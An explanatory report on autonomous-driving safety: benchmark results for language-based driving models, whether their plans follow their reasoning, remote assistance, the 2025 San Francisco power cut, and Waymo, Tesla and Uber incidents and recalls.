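Researchers often test large pre-trained models on WOD-E2E, Waymo's set of 4,021 unusual scenes. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* gives the share of such scenes in driving as less than 0.003%, but Xu and colleagues give it as 0.03%, which their published mileage supports.

For each scene, experts rated three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A model's plan receives the rating of the path it matches, and loses points quickly if it is too far from all three, down to a minimum of 4. The permitted distance is generous. At normal speeds, a plan can be 7.2 metres ahead of or behind the rated path after five seconds. The limit is half that for a car starting from a standstill, so a car that should wait at a road worker's stop sign could creep forward 3.6 metres without losing points.

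Seo and Joa (2026) have the highest published score on the hidden test set. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, they adjusted how strongly Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning affects its path. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) came very close with *GGDriver*, which doesn't use a language model. The table also includes results from *DriveMA* (2026), *Poutine* (2025), *FROST-Drive* (2026) and *SimWAM* (2026).

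| Model | Use of language when planning | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted | Writes reasoning, then plans | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | None | 8.110 |
| DriveMA-4B | Names a driving action, then plans | 8.079 |
| Poutine | Writes reasoning, then plans | 7.986 |
| FROST-Drive | None, but its image encoder comes from a vision-language model | 7.856 |
| SimWAM | None | 7.84 |
| HERMES | Gives written advice to a planner | 7.39 |

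The gap of 0.025 points between the first two is too small to rank them, because four successive versions of Seo and Joa's controller differed by as much on validation scenes.

GGDriver first proposes 64 paths. Before scoring each path, it finds the strip of road along it in the camera images and examines that strip in detail. The result is evidence that a planner can do well on these scenes without language. It doesn't show that a planner can do well without pre-training, because GGDriver starts from a small pre-trained image network.

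The leading scores are also close to the benchmark's practical ceiling. *Poutine* reports that the recorded drivers' own paths score only 8.13 on the validation scenes. A score near that level does not mean that a model drives as well as the recorded drivers. FluidTest, for example, found an added threat in 65% of Poutine's plans.

Roadworks should be a good test of general knowledge, because the layout changes and people may direct traffic by hand. But in Sun and colleagues' comparison, four of the five planners without a language model scored between 8.65 and 8.95 on construction scenes, while the best vision-language-action model scored 8.60. These scores are averages over scenes that range from a rough surface to a person directing traffic, so they do not show how often a model misreads a hand signal. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study, ROADWork, which found that strong general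 models do poorly in work zones unless developers adapt them.

### The evidence that knowledge transfers

Alpamayo 1.5 provides the strongest positive result. Seo and Joa did not retrain the model on Waymo's data. They converted Waymo's images to the model's camera geometry, converted the model's planned paths to suit Waymo's vehicle, and trained a small controller on 120 scenes to adjust the influence of the reasoning. Even without that controller, the model scored 8.24 on 358 other validation scenes. A model can therefore plan well, by this measure, in rare scenes from a fleet it was not trained on. However, the result does not separate the effect of internet data from that of Nvidia's own driving data.

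*Poutine* offers similar evidence from a much smaller set of driving data. A version of this three-billion-parameter model trained only on driving videos from Japan, where traffic keeps left, scored 7.74 on Waymo's validation scenes. Adding Waymo's training scenes raised the score to 8.12. The model thus had most of its ability to plan in these scenes before it was trained on any of Waymo's recordings. Removing language from training lowered the score from 8.12 to 7.94.

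*FROST-Drive* keeps the weights of its pre-trained image encoder fixed, so that training on driving data cannot overwrite what the encoder has learned. Overall, it scores only 0.08 points higher than UniPlan, an earlier planner, but it scores 0.44 points higher on Waymo's "Spotlight" scenes, a set of especially challenging cases. The encoder's general knowledge may therefore help most where driving data is scarcest, although FROST-Drive's training also targeted the benchmark's score directly.

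The most direct comparison uses KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual scenarios such as accidents, road closures and bad weather. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* scores each plan from 0 for a crash to 10 for an expert-like path. The general-purpose models GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 4.05 and 4.18 with no driving-specific training, while the conventional end-to-end driving models UniAD and DMAD averaged 3.29 and 3.52. Alpamayo 2 had the highest average, 5.06.

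This supports the hope, but UniAD and DMAD had to handle unfamiliar cameras as well as rare situations, and the cameras may explain some of their errors. AutoVLA, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, scored 3.13, below both. Scores were also low in absolute terms. Even Alpamayo 2 had a median of 3.5, while a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction scores at most 4.

### From recognising a hazard to steering around it

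A driving model has to locate a hazard as well as identify it. *nuReasoning* tested both abilities on recordings of rare scenes. Without extra training, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about a scene's geometry, but when it had to give an object's coordinates, only 2.4% of its answers were close enough. Its forecasts of other road users' movements were off by an average of 38 metres. A model like this might correctly describe a road worker holding a stop sign but place the worker in the wrong lane.

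Training on driving examples closed part of the gap, raising a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.3% to 52% on the coordinate questions. Even then, only 0.2% of its forecasts stayed, on average, within a metre of the real movement. This helps explain why Alpamayo and similar models use a separate component for the path.

Written reasoning also takes time. *nuReasoning* compared two versions of a small driving model on the same graphics processor. The version that wrote out its reasoning before planning took 1,712 milliseconds and scored 70.2 out of 100. The version that learned from the same kind of explanations but did not write any took 202 milliseconds and scored 70.9. A car at 50 km/h travels about 24 metres in 1,712 milliseconds and about 3 metres in 202 milliseconds.

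Most of the benefit seems to come from using explanations in training. The model scored 65.0 when it learned only from recorded paths. It scored 73.1 when it also learned to answer questions about the positions of objects, the reasons for the driver's decision and the likely results of other actions, even though it wrote nothing while driving. Developers can therefore avoid much of the delay, but the car then produces no explanation for engineers to check.

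An adviser in the cloud doesn't hold up the planner, but its advice may describe a scene that has already changed. *HERMES* does not measure the effect of outdated advice, because Tang and colleagues prepared all the advice in advance. On validation scenes, removing the advice lowered the score from 6.81 to 6.21. People had corrected the advice for those scenes, so the gain from uncorrected advice could be smaller. Removing the car's recent motion had a larger effect, lowering the score to 5.51.

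### Whether the path follows the reasoning

A model may describe the right manoeuvre and then plan a different one. On KITScenes LongTail, researchers extracted the steering and acceleration actions from each model's written reasoning and compared them with the path it planned. Depending on the model, at least one action differed in 50% to 97% of scenarios. The path planned by Alpamayo 2, the best planner, fully matched its reasoning in only 14% of scenarios, though about 56% of its individual actions matched.

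When a model's written plan conflicted with its path, the written plan was usually better. The researchers converted the written actions into paths with a simple model of how a car moves, which improved the scores of eight of the ten models. For AutoVLA, the written plan was better in 86% of the conflicts where one was better than the other. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose paths were better than their explanations.

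In four driving models, removing the reasoning changed the average score by no more than 0.16 points. Even nonsensical reasoning had only a moderate effect on the two Alpamayo models. This limits both the harm from an invented obstacle in the text and the benefit of a correct warning. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* concludes that the written reasoning is more trustworthy for audits than people commonly assume. That is true of its quality as a plan, but an engineer cannot rely on it to explain why the car acted as it did.

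These tests did not let the car drive. Seo and Joa did, and their results suggest a larger role for reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 builds its path in ten steps. At each step, Seo and Joa calculated the next adjustment to the path once without the reasoning (v₀) and once with it (v₁), then used

v = v₀ + w × (v₁ − v₀)

With w = 0 the text has no influence, and w = 1 gives the original model. The controller chooses w at each step. The table shows the results of ten-second drives in AlpaSim. A scene counts as passed if the car causes no collision and stays on the road.

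| Weight of the reasoning | Scenes passed, of 300 | Collisions caused by the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 (original model) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

Each scene ran only once per setting, so differences of about ten scenes may be due to chance. Still, removing the reasoning gave the worst result, whereas in an open-loop test it had brought the paths 3% closer to the recorded ones. Tests on recordings may therefore underestimate the value of reasoning.

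Mistaken reasoning can make a model drive worse, though. In one scene, the text called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the original model followed it. Seo and Joa cite earlier work in which fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene. Their controller reduces the influence of such text without detecting the error. But it learned when to do so from scenes with known good paths, and no such paths exist for situations missing from the data.

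*Language2Drive* (You, Fan et al., 2026) tested whether verbal instructions control the car at all by running each scene twice with conflicting but safe instructions, such as turning left and going straight. A model that always turns left would succeed in one run of that pair but not both. Among the main models tested in the simulator, 93.2% of successful runs came from pairs in which the other run failed. In reconstructions of real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions and never left the road, but it also never succeeded in both runs of a pair. The instructions came from a passenger, so this is only indirect evidence about police signals. But a model whose path hardly changes when the instructions change may also fail to act on a hazard it has correctly described.

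### What pre-training leaves hidden

Pre-training reduces distribution shift but doesn't remove it. The driving model in *nuReasoning* is built on a vision-language model with broad pre-training. It scored 52.6 on *nuReasoning*'s rare scenes after learning to drive from NAVSIM recordings, and 65.0 after learning from *nuReasoning*'s own recordings. Different cameras may explain some of the gap. Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 50.5 on the same scenes without extra training, despite its success on Waymo's. It scored about as high on avoiding collisions as three driving models trained on *nuReasoning*, but lost most of its points because its paths were less like the recorded drivers'.

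Examples of particular situations also remain valuable. With work zones limited to 20% of the training clips, the full model's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1, though the smaller training set may account for part of the drop. When Waymo fine-tuned a Gemini-based model on its rare scenes, the score rose only from 7.14 to 7.22.

The remaining gaps are harder to find. A developer can search its own driving logs for overturned lorries and count them, but it usually cannot search the pre-training data of another company's model. Without a record of that data, the developer cannot calculate a Good-Turing estimate of what is missing from it. A good answer about a lorry in a photograph is weak evidence that the model would recognise one at night, at a distance, through the car's own cameras.

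Tests may share these blind spots, because researchers now use large models to choose the test scenes. For *nuReasoning*, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10, and people reviewed only clips rated at least 5. They rejected about 18% of those, but would not have seen any dangerous scene that Gemini had rated as ordinary. Waymo also used Gemini to find its Spotlight scenes. A driving model based on Gemini could misread the same kinds of scene that Gemini left out of the test, and those errors would not affect its score.

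## Restricting where the car drives and calling on people for help

A developer can make a car safer without retraining it by excluding conditions with little training data from its operational design domain. This brings the deployment distribution closer to the training distribution. In the service with more night driving, running only by day would cut the detector's error rate from 0.86% to 0.1%.

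Restricting where and when the car drives works well for conditions that a company can check before a trip, such as the time of day, the type of road or a snow forecast. A lower speed limit also reduces the harm from unforeseen errors.

Restricting where the car drives gives less protection against events that can happen anywhere, such as a road worker holding up a sign. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 encounters are unlike anything in the training data, and the company stops driving in areas that account for half of all encounters and four of the five unfamiliar ones. The remaining 500 encounters include one unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar share falls from 0.5% to 0.2%.

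Conditions can also change during a trip. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that engineers have usually relied on a human operator, such as a pilot, to keep a machine within its limits. A driverless car has to refuse unsuitable trips itself, and respond safely if an unforeseen event suddenly puts it outside its domain. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The streets were within the permitted area, so the map boundary did not keep the cars off them.

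### What each extension brings back

Extending the domain brings back some of the mismatch that the restriction removed. On freeways the car must detect obstacles from further away, snow hides lane markings, and a new city has its own junctions and driving habits. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, and the cars kept encountering situations they could not handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A company can also restrict the domain again, as Waymo did in November 2026 when it stopped using interstates after California banned its cars from freeways.

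California's Public Utilities Commission requires a 30-day attestation, meant to ensure that a new fleet gains road experience before it carries passengers. The commission asked whether companies should submit another after changing their domain. Waymo (2026) replied that established operators already have that experience and should not need another attestation for expansions and other incremental changes.

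Past experience is good evidence about whatever the old and new areas share, but not about situations that occur only in the new one. Failures in those situations can also be hard to see in the fleet's average. If the new area makes up 5% of the mileage and the car fails ten times as often there, the average failure rate rises by only 45%.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car that cannot continue safely should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. It may slow down and pull over, or stop in its lane if it has nowhere to pull over. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026) gives the example of a truck pulling off the freeway if nobody answers its request for help. The main advantage is that the software often does not need to identify what has gone wrong.

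However, a stopped vehicle can cause a crash. A driver approaching at 110 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 113 metres to stop, and may not see that far around a bend. A car that stops to avoid a crash can also block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen cite 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews in San Francisco, a count that later rose to 74. None definitively showed that anyone was harmed, but each delay increased the risk to somebody else.

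Pulling over is a standard fallback, but it can be more dangerous than staying put if the software has misunderstood the scene. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but its software lost track of the pedestrian, and the car then pulled over, dragging the person underneath.

Waymo has a tool for cars that stop in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a specially trained agent can prompt the car to move out of the lane at 2 mph. At that speed, the car takes about 11 seconds to travel ten metres. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

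### Collision checks that do not need recognition

Lidar and radar can measure the distance to a solid object even if the software cannot identify it. If a car is travelling at v metres per second towards a stationary object d metres ahead, it must decelerate at v²/(2d) to stop in time. At 50 km/h and 20 metres, that is 4.8 m/s². A simple rule could apply the brakes whenever the required deceleration exceeds, say, 4 m/s².

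The rule should use the sensor measurements directly. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus because its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear half, which the sensors had detected. A check that used the sensor measurements might have prevented the crash, while one that relied on the tracking software would have made the same mistake.

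Such a check can still miss hazards that do not look like solid obstacles. Robotaxis have driven into wet concrete and dragged downed power lines and barrier tape along the street. Wet concrete can look like a flat road to a distance sensor, and a thin cable may reflect too little to stand out from noise. Steam or a drifting plastic bag can instead make the car brake needlessly.

Adding another type of sensor helps most if the sensors fail independently. If a camera and a lidar each independently miss one obstacle in 1,000, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if fog hides one obstacle in 10,000 from both sensors, both miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

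### What remote assistance requires

Once a car has slowed or stopped, somebody may have to decide what it should do next. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere responds to the car's requests or suggests a path. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without this help. He gives four requirements: the car must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, the assistant must have the time and authority to resolve the problem, and dangerous mistakes must be rare.

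It is difficult to determine when the car should request help because a model's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar input. If the software misclassifies a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and even an excellent human assistant cannot help. Setting the car to request help more readily adds unnecessary requests.

A live view may not be enough for the assistant to understand the scene. Koopman gives the example of a person lying on the ground, who may have tripped or been hit by the car. The car may also have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier. The assistant would have to review earlier footage, which takes time.

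Companies differ in how much authority they give their assistants. The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100 to 140 ms |
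| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office considers these delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. That research is most relevant to Tesla, because the other companies in the table do not let their assistants steer.

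For those companies, the time an assistant needs to understand the scene matters more. Koopman says this could take tens of seconds or longer, while Waymo says its average response, including the signal delay, takes "a matter of seconds". At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds and 139 metres in ten seconds. Waymo says it does not use remote assistance to avoid imminent collisions, so the car must handle those alone.

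The fourth requirement, that mistakes be rare, matters because the car may be unable to correct them. If it asks whether a traffic light is red and the assistant wrongly says no, the software is unlikely to discover the error in time. According to Markey's office, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. Waymo retrains its assistants every six months and immediately withdraws certification from those who make mistakes. But it declined to give Markey details of incidents in which remote assistance played a part, calling them confidential.

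### Who is in control

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants as advisers whose suggestions the software can use or reject. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, agrees that the assistants do not steer the cars but argues that deciding whether a light is red is part of driving.

The car's freedom to reject an assistant's advice is a safeguard in some cases. If the assistant suggests a path and a cyclist then enters it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But this freedom gives much less protection when the car has asked a question because its own sensors and software could not answer it.

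In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. If each request took 30 seconds, the assistants could answer 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles driven.

It is hard to judge whether this is enough, because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen and its software resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. Even if the average workload is light, a sudden surge in requests could overwhelm the staff.

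### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were affected at one point. The timeline below combines Waymo's account to the state commission with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

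| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for remote assistance rise well above normal. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car on its route delays its arrival by 40 minutes. |
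| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems. |

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire crew, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

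Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of nearly two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly count the stops as more than 1,500 separate cars. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, and in over 96% of all stops the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times.

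City records show 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. Seven of them blocked public transport, including one that delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The SFMTA considers these counts too low because its staff put running services ahead of paperwork. Waymo has not disclosed how long its cars obstructed traffic.

### Why the cars stopped

The software already had a suitable rule, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes also sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting at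 junctions added to the congestion.

How long a car waits for help depends on how many others ask at the same time. If 800 cars ask at the same moment, and 70 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, the last car waits about six minutes. If the same requests arrive evenly over an hour, the assistants receive only about 13 a minute and can handle 140.

Waymo also kept the service running for almost an hour after the surge began. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its representatives said at a city hearing in March 2026 that they normally let passengers finish their trips, and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic.

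Since then, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need less confirmation. SFCTA reports that the company now ranks problems by priority and gives its hotline staff more training. At the hearing, Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. From July 2026, a state law required companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

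These changes address the cause of the backlog, but they also reduce human checking at dark junctions. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often assistants had been correcting wrong decisions, which Waymo has not disclosed.

### When a whole fleet fails together

In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes Koopman's warning that cars running the same software do not act independently of one another as human drivers do. Even if 98% of 1,000 cars handle a power cut correctly, 20 still get stuck.

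The outcome can be much worse if the cars share a weakness. If each of 1,000 cars has an independent 2% chance of failing in an emergency, an average of 20 will get stuck, and almost never more than 40. If all the cars instead share a defect that 2% of emergencies trigger, the average is still 20, but one emergency in 50 stops the entire fleet. The average failure rate per car is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

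Stopped cars can also trap one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the software and the assistants handle each car separately.

A fix for dark traffic lights does not prevent other shared failures. During the 2026 Independence Day celebrations in San Francisco, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). The November floods stopped several cars during a single storm.

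Many cars can also lose their connection to the assistants at once. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network. Waymo's four assistance centres can take over each other's work if one fails, but this does not help if the cars lose their connection. Waymo says the cars can then find a place to pull over on their own. But after an earthquake, hundreds of cars might try to do this at once on damaged streets that emergency crews also need.

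Koopman recommends extra staff for surges and a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercise that US airports must hold every three years. The SFMTA wants companies to prepare emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them with the city. A rehearsal could reveal practical problems, such as an overloaded hotline, before a real disaster, but only for the kinds of emergency planners choose to rehearse.

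## Failures on public roads from 2018 to 2026

When driving software fails on a public road, the official record usually describes what the software did but not the data it was trained on. In the United States, a company that recalls a vehicle or its software sends a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The form has space for the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy, but none for training data, which companies rarely disclose elsewhere. A claim that missing training examples caused a particular failure is therefore usually an inference.

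Cars can stay on the road during a software recall because the company may only need to install an update. Sometimes it finishes before it files the report.

### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an employee behind the wheel was supposed to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path.

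The board also found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing. This flaw came from a wrong assumption by the engineers, not from a gap in the training data. More images of people pushing bicycles might have made the classification more consistent, but the software still would not have predicted that a pedestrian would cross outside a marked crossing.

The board named the employee's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's category changes. The company sold its self-driving unit before launching a driverless service, so there is little road experience to show how well the change works.

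### Driver assistance in glare and fog

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, a step that can lead to a recall. NHTSA is mainly examining whether the software detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras and warns the driver in time.

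An investigation does not establish a defect, and the public record does not show whether Tesla's training data contained too little glare or fog. Tesla's fleet has driven 10 billion supervised miles, so a lack of recordings seems unlikely, but Tesla may have kept or labelled few that show these conditions. More examples could train the software to recognise when glare has obscured a camera's view and to slow down, but not to detect a pedestrian whom the glare hides completely.

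### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from the side of the bus, is extended. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 similar violations, according to MPR News' *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

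Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. When a car was waiting for a bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the road. The feature was not new, but it caused this behaviour only after Waymo changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users.

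The timeline combines Waymo's filing with School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases the software version with the new prediction method. |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm folds back. This is the first case Waymo knows of. |
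| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation. |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs a corrected version on all affected cars. |
| November 20 | The Austin district reports five violations since November 5 and demands that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. |
| Early December | Waymo tests two cars with seven of the district's buses. |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. |
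| Mid-January 2026 | The district's count reaches 24, including a violation on January 12. |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. |

The official cause is thus a fault introduced by a new software version, and the filing does not mention missing training data. The cars had recognised the bus well enough to slow down or stop. One can infer that Waymo's tests before the August release contained too few such encounters to reveal the change, but the filing does not describe those tests.

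Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The company pointed out that nobody had been injured. It also believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and it refused to suspend service during school travel hours, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

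The figures from Austin cannot confirm the comparison with human drivers. Cameras on the district's 519 buses record slightly more than 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of these, but its cars are also a small share of the city's traffic. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered.

### What the school-bus update achieved

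The five violations that the district reported on November 20 are weak evidence that the update failed. Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17, so some of those cars may have been running the old version. The violations in December and January are stronger evidence, because every affected car had the update by then.

The district had tried to help in early December by lending Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, told School Transportation News that his staff did whatever Waymo asked, but that the cars committed another two or three violations afterwards.

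A session like this can record how different buses, lights and stop arms look to the car's sensors. It is less suited to reproducing a busy road on which the software may wrongly classify the car as blocking somebody, which was the fault described in Waymo's filing. The session also does not prove that Waymo's training data lacked school buses, since engineers would want such a test after any failure.

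At least one violation followed a remote assistant's mistake, according to Senator Markey's office. The November update stopped the software from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for the bus, but it could not correct a remote assistant's wrong answer.

Some of the other violations may also have had causes that the update did not address. The recall covered cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then moved too soon. NHTSA's December 2025 questions to Waymo used a broader definition that included passing a bus at any time while its stop arm was out. Hafezizadeh said that some cars had not stopped at all. These cars may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, which would be more consistent with a gap in the training data, but no public document establishes this.

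NHTSA will use its recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, but the public filing does not give the total.

A majority of incidents after the update shows that the problem continued, but not that the update had no effect. The first known case came eight weeks before Waymo finished installing the update, and the query opened more than 50 weeks after installation was finished. If 60% of the incidents happened in that later period and were spread evenly over it, the weekly rate fell by about three-quarters. If that 60% had all happened by the end of March, the rate up to then fell by only a little over a third. In both cases, growth in the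 fleet would make the improvement per mile larger.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, especially if it holds in Austin, where every district bus has a camera. But schools close for the summer, and violations may never lead to citations in places without such cameras.

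NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 accident in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

### Water the car had detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and still drove in. Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water on April 4, according to Traffic Technology Today.

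In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads. The San Antonio car had recognised the hazard, so it needed a different response, more than a better detector, to stay out of the water.

The filing does not mention training data. A gap in that data is plausible, because most recordings of water on a road probably show puddles that a driver can cross safely at reduced speed. A model that imitates those drivers would learn to slow down and continue. Recordings of deep floods should be rarer, and many drivers avoid such roads. However, this is an inference, and a badly chosen rule could have produced the same behaviour.

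Stopping for all standing water would not be a good solution either. Water five centimetres deep can look much the same as water fifty centimetres deep, and a car that stops for a puddle on a fast road may cause a rear-end collision.

As a first fix, Waymo restricted its operational design domain on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. A Waymo spokesperson told The Next Web (2026) that the company had "identified an area of improvement" and was adding safeguards. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

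The restriction depended on predicting where water would collect and applied only to higher-speed roads. In November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco.

### Freeway roadworks

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them in California. Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks.

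According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. A car with the wrong priorities may detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid a danger it ranks as worse, while a car that fails to recognise the roadworks may treat the closed lane as open. The filing does not give the number of incidents due to each failure.

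The failure of recognition is the one more likely to have come from a gap in the training data. Waymo certainly had examples of roadworks in general, since construction is one of the categories in its published collection of unusual scenes. Any missing examples were probably of particular arrangements, such as a closed freeway ramp or widely spaced cones on a high-speed road. Recordings of roadworks on city streets may not be enough to teach a car how to handle those. The filing neither confirms nor rules out such a gap.

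Waymo began installing new software on June 16. The update improved the recognition of freeway roadworks, prioritized them over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned roadworks better and let remote assistants do more if a car entered a work zone. Waymo told ABC7 Los Angeles that service on ordinary streets continued as normal (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Freeway driving resumed on June 25.

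The problem returned in the autumn. Citing the recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, when cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car on another Bay Area freeway tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

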